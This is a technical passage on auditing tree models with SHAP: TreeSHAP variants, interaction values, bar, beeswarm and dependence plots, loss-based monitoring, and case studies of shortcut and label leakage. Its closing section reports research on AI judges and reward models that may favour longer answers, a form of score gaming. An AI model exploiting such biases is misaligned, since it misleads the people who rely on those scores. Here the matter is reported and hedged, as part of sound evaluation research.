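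Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives no credit to a feature that never appears in a tree, but it can give credit to a feature that appears without affecting the tree's output. Suppose the labels depend only on length, and one tree in a random forest must split first on correctness because length was not among the features randomly drawn for that split. The tree then splits on length in both branches, so its output depends only on length. For a long correct answer, path-dependent TreeSHAP still gives correctness a credit of 0.2, the same as conditional SHAP gave it in the length-only model. A non-zero path-dependent credit is therefore weaker evidence of reliance than a non-zero interventional credit.

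### The interventional algorithm

Interventional TreeSHAP compares the case being explained with one background row at a time and averages the results. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) prove that the algorithm works in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*. The original paper did not include a proof.

The algorithm checks whether the case, the background row, or both would follow the path to a leaf at each split. If neither would, no mixture of the two can reach the leaf, and the leaf contributes nothing. If both would, the split makes no difference. Otherwise, the split's feature goes into group X if only the case would follow the path, or group Z if only the background row would. A mixture reaches the leaf only when it takes every X feature from the case and every Z feature from the background row. If a feature is in both groups, no mixture can do this, so the leaf contributes nothing.

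Out of all the possible sets, then, just one reaches the leaf, and the Shapley sum collapses to a single term. With a features in X, b in Z and a leaf value of y, each feature gets

$$\text{in }X:\ \frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,y\qquad\qquad \text{in }Z:\ -\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,y$$

If the case is the long correct answer and the background row is a short wrong answer, both fractions equal one half at every leaf.

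| Leaf | In X | In Z | Added to length | Added to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long correct, 1.0 | both features | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Long wrong, 0.7 | length | correctness | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| Short correct, 0.3 | correctness | length | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Short wrong, 0.1 | none | both features | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.65 | 0.25 |

These totals match the credits found earlier by averaging over orders. The order of the splits does not affect the totals, because both trees have the same four leaves with the same features in X and Z.

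For one case and one background row, the running time is proportional to the number of nodes in the trees. With B background rows it is O(TLB), so doubling the background doubles it. A small background makes the credits less precise. If an auditor drew 100 rows at random from a much larger collection with the same mix of answers, the standard error of length's credit for the long correct answer would be about 0.03, a tenth of the credit. With 1,000 rows it would be about 0.01.

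Filom and colleagues avoid this trade-off for symmetric trees, in which all splits at the same level use the same feature and threshold. CatBoost, another gradient-boosting library, builds such trees. In a symmetric tree, the training counts at the leaves give all the probabilities needed for the interventional calculation. Filom and colleagues' algorithm calculates every leaf's credits in advance, then looks them up for each new case. Both versions of the exam tree are symmetric, so the leaf counts of 45, 5, 5 and 45 are enough to calculate length's interventional credit of 0.3275.

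### Which version the software runs

In the SHAP package's current documentation, the option that chooses between the variants, "feature_perturbation", defaults to "auto". With this setting, the package computes interventional values if the user supplies background data and path-dependent values otherwise. An auditor of the length-first exam tree would see 0.3275 or 0.3875 for length depending on whether she supplied the 100 answers as background. This rule dates from version 0.47.0, released in March 2025 according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). Before that, Lundberg and colleagues (2019) described the path-dependent variant as the default, and Filom and colleagues (2023) described the interventional one. Another package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent variant by default.

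The documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 background rows. Supplying more may not help, because the Independent masker, one of the objects SHAP uses to hold background data, keeps only 100 rows unless the user raises the limit. Since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, the package has logged a message when it draws a smaller sample from the background. An audit report should therefore state the package version, the variant, and the number of background rows actually used.

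### Gain, split counts and the Saabas method

Tree libraries had feature importance measures long before SHAP. Gain is the total reduction in the model's error, or in the mixing of labels within branches, from all the splits on a feature. Split count is the number of splits that use the feature. Both describe the whole model, while the Saabas method explains single predictions. It follows a case down the tree and, at each split, credits the change in the average prediction to the feature used there.

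Lundberg and colleagues showed that all three are inconsistent, because a feature's importance can fall when the model is changed to depend on it more. They compared two small trees that predict a person's risk from fever and cough. Model A gives a risk of 80 to someone with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. Model B adds 10 whenever the person has a cough, so cough matters more than in Model A. Model A splits on fever first, and Model B splits on cough first. With equal numbers of people in all four combinations of symptoms, the measures for cough are as follows.

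| Importance of cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value, person with both symptoms | 30 | 35 |
| Saabas value, same person | 40 | 25 |
| Gain, as reduction in variance | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 2 | 1 |

Only the SHAP value rises. In Model B, the other three measures also rank fever above cough, although cough has the larger effect.

The Saabas method fails because it considers features only in the order they appear along the case's path, whereas SHAP averages over all orders. Lundberg and colleagues found that when an outcome requires several conditions to hold together, Saabas gives splits near the root much less credit than splits near the leaves. The exam tree shows the opposite pattern. If it splits on length first, Saabas gives length 0.425 and correctness only 0.03, because most long answers are correct, so knowing the length already brings the expected score close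 to 1.0. If it splits on correctness first, Saabas gives correctness 0.385 and length 0.07. The SHAP package still offers the Saabas method as a fast, rough option named "approximate", with a warning that it lacks the consistency guarantee.

Gain and split count also differ between the two trees. With the exam scores as labels and gain measured as reduction in variance, length gets 97 per cent of the gain in the length-first tree and 21 per cent in the other. In both trees, gain ranks the root feature higher, but split count ranks the other feature higher because it has two splits and the root feature has one.

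SHAP's advantage over these measures depends on the variant. Path-dependent TreeSHAP treats fever and cough consistently because they are independent in the example. When features are correlated, it can fail in the same way as the older measures. Suppose a developer retrains the length-first exam scorer so that length has a slightly larger effect, and the new tree splits on correctness first. The path-dependent credit for length on a long correct answer would then fall from 0.3875 to about 0.19. Consistency is guaranteed only if unknown features are filled in the same way for both models, and here changing the tree changes how the algorithm fills them in. Interventional SHAP avoids this problem if the background data stays the same.

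### Probabilities and log-odds

For a yes/no label, gradient-boosted trees usually add up their outputs on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), and then convert the total to a probability. By default, the SHAP package explains a model's "raw" output, which is log-odds for XGBoost classifiers and probability for scikit-learn's random forests. An auditor who compares these two kinds of model with default settings is therefore comparing attributions on different scales.

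The same change in probability produces a larger change in log-odds near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.4 to the log-odds, but going from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.5. A feature that mostly moves predictions near 0 or 1 therefore receives larger attributions in log-odds than in probabilities, relative to a feature that moves predictions in the middle.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the exam scores are probabilities of passing, and an auditor asks why a long correct answer scores higher than wrong answers. She uses five short wrong answers and the five long wrong ones as the background. The log-odds of 1.0 are infinite, so the calculation uses 0.999.

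| Credit for | In probability | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.325 | 2.70 |
| Correctness | 0.274 | 4.88 |

Switching from probability to log-odds moves the top rank from length to correctness. Correctness gains because it accounts for the step from 0.7 to 0.999, which is about half the size of the step from 0.1 to 0.7 in probability but about twice the size in log-odds. The ranking still changes if 0.999 is replaced with 0.99, which gives log-odds credits of 2.12 for length and 3.15 for correctness.

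Both rankings are valid, because log-odds are what the trees add up and probabilities are what the user sees. If people's decisions depend on the probability, an auditor should explain the probability, but the package can do this only with the interventional variant. She can't convert each log-odds credit to a probability separately, because only the sum of the credits and the base value converts to the model's predicted probability.

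### SHAP interaction values

A SHAP value combines what a feature contributes alone with its share of any joint effects. SHAP interaction values separate the two. For features i and j, Lundberg and colleagues define

$$\Phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{2\,(M-1)!}\left[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\right]$$

The bracket measures how much one feature's contribution changes when the other becomes known. The 2 in the denominator divides the joint effect equally between the two features, so Φ<sub>ij</sub> equals Φ<sub>ji</sub>. A feature's main effect, Φ<sub>ii</sub>, is its SHAP value minus all its interaction values.

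An example in the SHAP documentation shows why the separation can matter. A model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on, and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 0.5. When both features are on, each gets a SHAP value of −0.25. All of that value comes from the interaction, because knowing only one feature leaves the expected output at 0.5, which makes both main effects zero. Without the separation, the SHAP values might suggest that each feature lowers the output.

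For a tree ensemble, the path-dependent algorithm can compute the interactions by running twice for each feature, once with that feature fixed as known and once with it fixed as unknown. This takes O(TMLD²) time, M times as long as computing ordinary SHAP values. The results for one prediction form an M-by-M table with main effects on the diagonal, and each feature's row adds up to its SHAP value.

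For the long correct exam answer, each feature's interventional interaction value is ½(1.0 − 0.85 − 0.65 + 0.545) = 0.0225. The main effects are 0.305 for length and 0.105 for correctness. The interaction is positive because length adds 0.7 to a correct answer but only 0.6 to a wrong one. Its total across the two features is 0.045 rather than the full 0.1 because only the 45 short wrong answers in the background differ from this answer on both features.

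The path-dependent interaction value for each feature is −0.0375 if the tree splits on length first and −0.1175 if it splits on correctness first. These values are negative because length and correctness carry much of the same information, so once one is known, the other adds less to the expected score. An auditor who took the negative sign as a fact about the scorer would conclude that length raises the scores of correct answers less than those of wrong ones, when it actually raises them more.

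## Reading dominance and gaming in bar, beeswarm and dependence plots

A SHAP value explains one prediction, but an auditor usually wants to know how a model behaves over thousands, so she computes SHAP values for every case in a dataset and plots them feature by feature. The exam scorer, with interventional SHAP and all 100 answers as background, has only four kinds of case to plot.

| Answers | Score | SHAP value of length | SHAP value of correctness |
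|---|---|---|---|
| 45 short wrong | 0.1 | −0.3225 | −0.1225 |
| 5 short correct | 0.3 | −0.3475 | 0.1025 |
| 5 long wrong | 0.7 | 0.3025 | −0.1475 |
| 45 long correct | 1.0 | 0.3275 | 0.1275 |
| **Mean absolute SHAP** | | **0.325** | **0.125** |

The bar chart is the simplest of the three common plots. It has one bar per feature, showing the feature's mean absolute SHAP, which is the average size of its SHAP values, ignoring their signs. If the signs were kept, positive and negative values would cancel. For example, the 100 SHAP values for length average exactly zero, although length moves every score by about a third of a point.

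Length accounts for 0.325 of a total of 0.45, or 72 per cent, so it dominates the chart. An auditor who expected correctness to drive the scores has good reason to look further. But the bar does not show direction, so a scorer that penalised long answers as heavily as this one rewards them could produce the same bar.

### Why no share marks a shortcut

No fixed share of total attribution, such as 50 per cent, separates shortcuts from sound features, because legitimate features often dominate. Lundberg and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted model on data from 14,407 Americans, examined in the early 1970s, to predict their risk of death over the following twenty years. Age ranked first among 79 features, as it should in a model of mortality. Sex ranked second, and the difference in predicted risk between men and women was about the same as that from seven years of age.

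The share also depends on which cases the auditor explains. Suppose the same exam scorer marks a different set of 100 answers, only four of them long. Half of the long answers and half of the short ones are correct. Length's mean absolute SHAP value falls to 0.05 and correctness's to 0.10, which is now two thirds of the total. The scorer relies on length as heavily as before, and length's bar is short only because few answers in the new set are long.

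Length's share also depends on the choice of value function. On the original answers, conditional SHAP would give length 56 per cent instead of 72. If an audit failed any model in which one feature had more than 60 per cent, the scorer would pass or fail depending on a software setting.

A very short bar does not prove that the model ignores a feature either. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct a model that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every real case. Their data have two features, and all the cases lie on a ring when plotted. Interventional SHAP combines feature values from different cases, so it also runs the model on points off the ring. They choose the model's outputs at those points so that the contributions cancel everywhere on the ring.

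They found those outputs with a linear program, so the example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common. Either way, their remedy takes little work. The auditor shuffles each column of the data separately, computes the feature's SHAP values for the shuffled rows, and averages their absolute values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if this average is small, dropping the feature has little effect on the predictions. A large average is harder to interpret, because the shuffled rows may include combinations of values that never occur.

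### What a beeswarm plot adds

A beeswarm plot has one row per feature and one dot per case. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour is the feature's own value, by default red for high and blue for low. Where many cases have similar SHAP values, the dots pile up. In the exam scorer's row for length, 50 blue dots sit near −0.32 and 50 red ones near 0.33, so the plot shows the direction of length's effect, which the bar chart leaves out.

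It also separates how large an effect is from how many cases it touches. Mean absolute SHAP merges the two. If a yes/no feature is present in a share p of cases and adds d to the score, independently of everything else, its SHAP value is d(1 − p) where it is present and −dp where it is absent. Its mean absolute SHAP is therefore

$$p\cdot d(1-p)+(1-p)\cdot dp=2p(1-p)\,d$$

A flag might appear in 2 per cent of rows and add 0.9, while another feature appears in half the rows and adds 0.3.

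| | Rare flag | Common feature |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rows | 2% | 50% |
| Added to the score | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| SHAP value when present | 0.882 | 0.15 |
| SHAP value when absent | −0.018 | −0.15 |
| **Mean absolute SHAP** | **0.035** | **0.15** |

In the bar chart, the flag's bar is less than a quarter as long as the common feature's. Yet the flag almost decides the outcome wherever it appears. In a beeswarm plot of 1,000 cases, it would produce 20 red dots far to the right of all the others.

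The auditor has to make sure that the flag's row appears in the plot. According to the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, the plot shows ten features by default and orders them by mean absolute SHAP, which favours broad effects over rare large ones. The documentation suggests sorting by the largest absolute value instead to find features that matter greatly to a few people. The flag would rank first with that setting.

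Rare large effects occur in real models. In the mortality study, blood protein had a short bar, but high values greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. Many medical tests had similar tails, always towards higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues explain that an abnormal measurement can signal many ways to die early, while there are few ways to live abnormally long. So a tail of distant dots does not by itself indicate a shortcut. The auditor can examine those cases one at a time, for instance with a waterfall plot, which lists each feature's contribution to a single prediction.

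A rare group is easy to miss if its effect is not extreme. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a beeswarm plot can bury small but clinically important groups among the majority, and that it can hide interactions. Both problems appear in the exam scorer's plot. In the row for length, the five long wrong answers, which the scorer wrongly passes, sit only 0.025 to the left of the 45 long correct ones. They stand apart more clearly in the row for correctness, but the plot doesn't link an answer's dots across rows, so a reader can't see that a large credit for length outweighed the penalty for being wrong.

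### Reading height and spread in a dependence plot

A dependence plot shows one feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis, again with one dot per case. For a feature such as blood pressure, the dots show how the contribution changes as the value increases. Length in the exam scorer takes only two values, so its dots form two columns.

A dot's height can differ greatly from the effect of changing the feature. A long correct answer has a length credit of 0.3275, but shortening it would lower the model's output by 0.7. The credit is smaller because half the background answers are already long. The gap between the columns is a better estimate of the effect. It is 0.675 for correct answers, where the true effect is 0.7, and 0.625 for wrong answers, where the true effect is 0.6.

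Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, make the related point that a SHAP value is not a slope and does not describe the model's behaviour close to the case. A doctor therefore cannot use it to work out how a change in a patient's blood pressure would change the prediction. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, argue that SHAP values can be tied to the prediction only when interactions are weak, and that the values can be unstable even without them. They want whoever supplies an explanation to attach a card stating how stable it is and which conclusions it supports.

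Interactions appear in a dependence plot as vertical spread, where cases with the same feature value have different SHAP values. Long exam answers sit at two heights, 0.3275 if correct and 0.3025 if wrong, because length adds more to a correct answer. In the mortality model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 added between 0.2 and 0.6 to the logarithm of the risk.

The usual first step is to colour the dots by a second feature. When Lundberg and colleagues coloured the blood pressure plot by age, age explained most of the spread, because high blood pressure raised the model's predicted risk more in younger people. They then confirmed this with SHAP interaction values. In the exam scorer, length's interaction with correctness is 0.0225 for long correct answers and −0.0025 for long wrong ones. Subtracting the interaction from length's SHAP values removes the spread, leaving both groups at 0.305.

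With more features, removing pairwise interactions may not be enough, because three or more features can act jointly. Bordt and von Luxburg show this for a model that predicts income from ten features. As they account for interactions among more features, the spread of the dots for age narrows, but the dots fall on a single curve only when all ten features are included. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that colouring also fails when the interactions are complex. Their method repeatedly splits the data into regions where a feature's effect is as uniform as possible, and plots each region separately. In bicycle rental data, for example, the hour of the day has one effect on working days and another on days off, and a single average curve fits neither well.

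A developer can also prevent the spread by forbidding the suspected feature to interact with others during training. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proves that the feature's SHAP dependence plot then matches its partial dependence plot, apart from a vertical shift. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output when every case is given the same value of the feature, so an auditor can read the dots as the effect of changing that feature alone. Mayer demonstrated this on 82,017 synthetic insurance claims, using an XGBoost model without interactions. With everything else fixed, being female added 0.32 to the logarithm of the expected cost, which raised the expected cost by about 38 per cent. But an auditor who retrains a model this way is examining a different model, which may be less accurate.

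### Spread that comes from correlation

Vertical spread in a dependence plot indicates an interaction in the model only if the auditor uses interventional SHAP. For the model that outputs only length, interventional SHAP places every long answer at 0.5, but conditional SHAP places long correct answers at 0.3 and long wrong ones at 0.7. The model has no interaction, so the spread comes entirely from the correlation in the data. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the same false spread if the tree splits on correctness before length.

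Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, call these two sources synergy, where features have a joint effect beyond their separate ones, and redundancy, where features carry overlapping information. Conditional SHAP divides both among the features in the same way, so the values alone can't show which is present.

They recommend training an additive model, which sums a separate effect for each feature, and checking whether it matches the original model's accuracy or predictions. If it does, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy on that dataset. The exam scorer nearly passes this check, since the best additive fit to its scores is off by 0.005 for 90 answers and by 0.045 for the other ten.

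The check is good at finding synergy but not redundancy. The length-only model is additive and would pass, yet its conditional SHAP values still show the false spread. This is consistent with Enouen and Liu's theorems, because their proof that SHAP succeeds doesn't cover some additive models when features are correlated. An auditor who wants to read spread as interaction should use interventional values and treat the additive model as a supplement.

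### Patterns that deserve a closer look

Some shapes in these plots are typical of shortcuts, but each can also have an innocent cause. The shapes help an auditor decide which features to investigate first.

Two separate clusters of dots, one for low feature values and one for high, suggest that the model uses the feature as a switch. Length shows this pattern in the exam scorer. The pattern is more suspicious in a feature that should matter by degrees, such as a word count, than in a yes/no feature, which has only two values. Sex also splits the mortality model's dots into two groups, which is reasonable because men in that population died earlier.

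A sudden jump at an administrative cut-off is another warning. If predicted illness rises sharply at the age when people qualify for a screening programme, the model may be tracking who gets tested rather than who is ill. But the cut-off can also change the outcome itself, for instance when qualifying gives people access to treatment. A jump can also reflect a real scheduling routine. In a hospital model that predicts how long operations take, Lundberg and colleagues found that the time of day was especially useful just after 7:30 and 8:30 in the morning, when the hospitals schedule long planned operations. Tree models split on thresholds, so small steps at arbitrary values are expected and usually mean little.

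A third pattern is a reward that keeps rising without levelling off. Suppose an essay scorer received the word count and gave more credit for every extra hundred words, up to the longest essay in the data. Extra words should stop improving an essay past a certain point, so the auditor would suspect that the model was using length as a stand-in for quality. The pattern can also be innocent, because some effects continue across the whole observed range, as the effect of age on mortality largely does. A curve that flattens at the far end does not rule out a shortcut either, because a tree's output stays constant beyond its last threshold and the flat section may only show where the data ended.

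XGBoost accepts missing values and learns which branch to send them down, so a model can come to rely on whether a value was recorded. If a laboratory result is missing because a doctor saw no need for the test, the blank reflects her judgement that the patient was fairly well. That may be useful information while doctors order tests in the same way, but it becomes a shortcut when a new hospital tests everyone. Missing values have no position on the horizontal axis of a dependence plot, so the auditor should plot them separately.

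Domain experts most readily notice an effect whose sign looks wrong, such as a serious illness that lowers a patient's predicted risk. Patients with that illness may have received more intensive care in the training data, and relying on this pattern would be dangerous if the model were used to decide who gets that care. But a surprising sign can also be correct given the other features. Among essays that make the same number of valid points, the longer ones may well be worse, so a model that includes the number of points as a feature could reasonably penalise length.

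### Attributing the error instead of the prediction

All these plots show how features affect the model's predictions, but not whether they make those predictions better or worse. To find out, an auditor can attribute the loss, which measures the error for a single case. The calculation is the same, except that the value function returns the expected loss given the known features, with the case's true label held fixed. A negative value means the feature reduces the error. The method needs labels, and Lundberg and colleagues' software supports it only with the interventional variant.

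For the exam scorer, let the label be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the loss be the squared difference between score and label.

| Answers | Loss | Credited to length | Credited to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 short wrong | 0.01 | −0.337 | −0.137 |
| 5 short correct | 0.49 | 0.251 | −0.154 |
| 5 long wrong | 0.49 | 0.251 | −0.244 |
| 45 long correct | 0 | −0.297 | −0.097 |
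| Average | 0.0535 | −0.260 | −0.125 |

On average, length reduces the error more than twice as much as correctness does. But in the ten conflict cases, where length and correctness point to different verdicts, length raises the error by about 0.25, while correctness still lowers it. An auditor who looked only at the averages would miss this harm and conclude that length was the scorer's most valuable feature.

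Averaged loss attribution therefore can't expose a shortcut while the shortcut works, but it becomes useful when the link starts to weaken. With the original background, if half of all new answers were conflict cases, evenly divided between the two kinds, length's average would shrink from −0.26 to −0.03. Above about 56 per cent conflict cases, it would turn positive, meaning that relying on length added to the scorer's errors. Correctness would still reduce the error.

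### Monitoring a hospital model

Lundberg and colleagues tested this kind of monitoring on the hospital model. Their data covered 147,000 procedures over four years, with 2,185 features known before surgery, including diagnoses, the type of procedure and the operating room. The model predicted how long the patient would spend in the room. They trained it on the first year and used the next three to simulate deployment, plotting each feature's contribution to the loss over time.

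They deliberately introduced one fault by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 two thirds of the way through the data, a mistake that a software update could easily cause. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error because the two rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures. In the plot for the room 6 feature, the values moved clearly from negative to positive at the swap, which meant that the feature had been improving the predictions and was now making them worse.

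The plots also showed two problems that nobody had planted. In one case, the error attributed to the general anaesthesia feature spiked shortly after the simulated deployment began. The researchers traced the spike to one hospital, where a temporary fault had broken the link between two parts of the electronic record, so the field for the type of anaesthesia stayed blank instead of filling in automatically when staff completed a note.

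The other problem developed slowly. One feature marked patients who were having an ablation for atrial fibrillation, which treats an irregular heartbeat by scarring heart tissue. The feature reduced the model's error at first, but gradually became less useful and eventually increased it. The hospital had started using a catheter that freezes tissue, improved the older kind that burns it, and brought in specialised technologists. These changes shortened the procedure, but the model was still predicting the old durations. The data had not been corrupted. The difference between the first 30,000 cases of the test period and the last 60,000 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 5.4 × 10<sup>−19</sup>).

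The planted fault was an easier test than an auditor would normally face, because the researchers knew which of the 2,185 plots to open and when the change would come. Someone watching all of them would see many meaningless shifts and need a statistical threshold strict enough to allow for them. The two faults the researchers had not planted are stronger evidence that the method works in practice, but the plots showed only which feature had gone wrong and when. The researchers had to go back to the hospital to learn that a broken record system had caused one fault and better medicine the other.

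## Audits in which attributions exposed a shortcut or leak

### A water-quality label made from its own inputs

Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026), in *AquaSense-ICS*, audited a model trained on the first release of their own dataset. The data came from a small sensor station beside a water container and from a simulation of a water network. The model, a random forest of 200 trees, used 28 input columns to predict whether each row's quality label was Very Good, Good or Poor. Its accuracy was 0.9976 on a test set made up of a random fifth of the 47,376 rows.

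In the data Neji and colleagues used, 20 of the 28 columns were altered copies of four sensor readings, such as temperature with random noise added. They ran path-dependent TreeSHAP on the test rows and, for each reading, added its mean absolute SHAP value to those of its copies.

| Reading, with its copies | Measured in | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Air | 50.1% |
| Total dissolved solids | Water | 33.0% |
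| Gas resistance | Air | 9.4% |
| Humidity | Air | 7.2% |
| Chlorine and turbidity (four columns, no copies) | Simulated water | 0.3% |

The interventional variant gave similar shares to the top two, 51.8 and 33.9 per cent. It is odd that air temperature dominates a model of water quality, and odder that three readings taken in the air account for 67 per cent of the total.

A fixed rule generated the label by comparing eight of the columns with thresholds, so the forest was mostly reconstructing that rule. A single decision tree given only those eight columns predicts the label with an accuracy of 0.9947.

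Neji and colleagues report that 99.7 per cent of the SHAP importance fell on the columns that define the label and their copies. That figure covers only the first four rows of the table and omits the chlorine and turbidity columns, which are also part of the labelling rule. All 28 inputs either define the label or copy a column that does, so the true share had to be 100 per cent, whatever the forest had learned. The high rank of air temperature was the useful clue, but only for someone who could look up the labelling rule.

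Neji and colleagues could not correct the model. They measured its performance by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight. A class's F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the cases in that class and is usually right when it predicts the class. Removing the 20 copies lowered macro-F1 only from 0.996 to 0.987, because the eight columns behind the rule remained, and removing those too would have left no inputs. A later label, based on water chemistry, rated all 20,795 samples it covered as Very Good, although the old label had rated 72 per cent of them Poor. A label with only one value gives a model nothing to predict, so Neji and colleagues stopped using either label as a target.

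They found a second leak. The station took a reading every second or two, so a random split puts near-copies of the test rows into the training data. On the real sensor rows of the current release, with the old label and the eight columns, a random forest scored 0.976 under a random split. Trained on the earlier rows and tested on the last ones, it scored 0.341 in a single run. The labelling rule did not change over time, so a forest that had fully learned it should have kept most of its score. Much of what this forest had learned apparently held only for rows close to its training data.

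The paper's abstract also gives a macro-F1 of 0.465, which is not comparable with the 0.9976 because it comes from a different task. In that task, models identify the type of cyber-attack, if any, from short windows of sensor readings. The random forest classified every test window as normal, so its F1 was 0.93 for normal windows and 0 for attacks, which average 0.465.

### A timestamp that identified the attack

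In *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vela and Pellicer (2026) trained XGBoost models to recognise attacks in network traffic. On Kitsune, a public collection of traffic recordings, a model given only ports, internet addresses and event times reached a macro-F1 of 0.984. Vela and Pellicer thought this was surprisingly high for so few features, and SHAP ranked the timestamp as the most important one.

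The Kitsune traffic dataset joins recordings from separate sessions, each with one type of attack, so a model can identify the attack from an event's timestamp. This shortcut doesn't help an investigator, who will meet attacks at other times. Without the timestamp, macro-F1 fell to 0.662. Vela and Pellicer also checked UNSW-NB15, another traffic dataset with absolute times, and did not find the problem there. They then added an automated test that fails if anyone adds an absolute timestamp back to the inputs.

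The 0.662 they take as the model's real ability to generalise may still be too high, because their random split could put events from the same session in both the training and test data. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, measured the effect of such a split on another dataset, of 3.6 million summaries of network connections. Splitting at random raised the share of attacks detected by up to 14 percentage points compared with holding out whole recordings.

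Roy and Minu also found a timestamp shortcut in their dataset, but without using SHAP. They checked when the traffic was recorded and saw that each type of attack occupied its own block of time. They then trained four kinds of model, with and without timestamps, and tested them on recordings not used in training.

| Macro-F1, per cent | Traffic behaviour only | With timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (gradient-boosted trees) | 92.58 | 99.28 |
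| Random forest | 92.59 | 97.37 |
| Neural network | 92.55 | 84.07 |
| Linear model | 90.62 | 90.62 |

Only the tree models scored higher with timestamps. A tree can isolate a block of time with two splits, while a linear model gives time a single slope and cannot pick out scattered days. The size of the gain is uncertain because the tree models' scores without timestamps had a standard deviation of about eight points across the three random splits. Holding out whole recordings did not expose the shortcut because the test recordings of an attack came from the same block of time as the training recordings.

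Removing all host addresses from the full set of inputs lowered LightGBM's score only from 88.36 to 88.07. The dataset review had also raised the suspicion that these addresses were a shortcut, because one machine had sent 99.5 per cent of the attack traffic in six of the seven attack categories. The small drop means that either the model relied little on the addresses or other inputs took their place. Removing ports and application details as well raised the score to 92.58, which suggests that those inputs had led the model to learn patterns specific to the test network.

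### Papers written after the drug was approved

A timestamp that depends on the recording session is clearly illegitimate, but other suspect features mix useful and leaked information. *Human genetic evidence is associated with drug approval across therapeutic areas* (2026) describes an XGBoost model that predicts drug approval for pairs of a biological target and a disease. One input is a score from text mining of published papers. Its mean absolute SHAP value was 0.44, compared with 0.11 for the next feature, somatic mutation, and 0.08 for genetic association, the subject of the paper.

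The paper concludes that the literature score's dominance most likely reflects leakage. Researchers may write more about a target after a drug for it has succeeded, in which case the score partly reflects the approval the model is supposed to predict. To reduce this problem, the model was retrained on approvals before 2015 and tested on later ones. Its AUC was 0.596 with the literature score and 0.532 without it, where 0.5 is chance.

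The drop does not show how much of the literature score's contribution was leakage. Some papers published before a drug's approval contain real evidence about the target, and removing the score discards that evidence too. The later test set was also affected by leakage, because the evidence scores for both periods included material published up to 2024. Separating leakage from real evidence would require literature scores as they stood before each approval.

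### Heart-attack screening, where medical review came first

The clearest measurement of a leak's effect comes from an audit in which SHAP did not find the leak. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used a 2022 health survey of 442,067 Americans to train ten kinds of model to identify respondents who said they had been diagnosed with a heart attack. With all 39 features, every model had an AUC between 0.8905 and 0.8933, close to the 0.89 that earlier studies of the survey reported.

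Two of the features were an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and whether the respondent had had a chest CT scan. Removing both lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, to between 0.8395 and 0.8440. This drop was about eleven times the remaining difference between the best and worst models (0.0045), so the two features affected AUC far more than the choice of model did.

AUC understates the drop in performance because only 5.7 per cent of respondents reported a heart attack. The area under the precision–recall curve is more sensitive to the share of flagged people who are real cases, and for XGBoost it fell from 0.428 to 0.264.

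Bin Tareaf and colleagues identified the two features through domain review, sorting all 39 features by their risk of leakage before fitting any model. They used TreeSHAP only to check how closely its ranking of features in XGBoost matched the importances read directly from a transparent model. A SHAP ranking might well have put both the angina diagnosis and age near the top, but an auditor could not have told from the ranking which one to remove.

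Whether the angina diagnosis is a leak depends on what the model is for. Angina can come before a heart attack, so it could reasonably help a cardiologist predict a patient's next one. The survey model was meant for screening, though, and doctors already know which of their patients have diagnosed heart disease. Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that others could reasonably draw the line between leaking and acceptable features elsewhere.

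### Gaming by length or format

None of these models uses a shortcut to produce a quality score, as the exam scorer does. Searches of recent preprints found no sound case in which SHAP on a tree model showed that length or format was driving a quality score, a preference label or an AI judge (a language model that grades answers), though such a case may still exist.

The evidence that AI judges favour length comes from methods other than feature attribution. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question graded by the same judge, adjusting for which model wrote them and their order. In one dataset, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking. In another, built from longer conversations, the gain reached three places. Longer answers could be gaming the judge, but they may also contain more of what a patient needs to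 know, and the adjustments did not hold content fixed.

Two studies came close to the missing case. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied TreeSHAP to gradient-boosted models that predict how well AI scorers agree with human raters, but the models' 33 features describe things like the scoring model, the prompt and the task, not the length of a student's answer. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) used SHAP beeswarm plots to relate preferences to rated attributes of the text, but did not test whether longer text is preferred even when its content is no better.

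*Whether or Where?* (2026) examined reward models, which score answers to help select better ones or train models to produce them. When the reward model saw mathematical answers without the questions, the top-scoring 1 per cent were less often correct than the rest and slightly shorter, so a preference for longer answers does not seem to explain their high scores. The paper cautions that such associations do not identify a causal shortcut.

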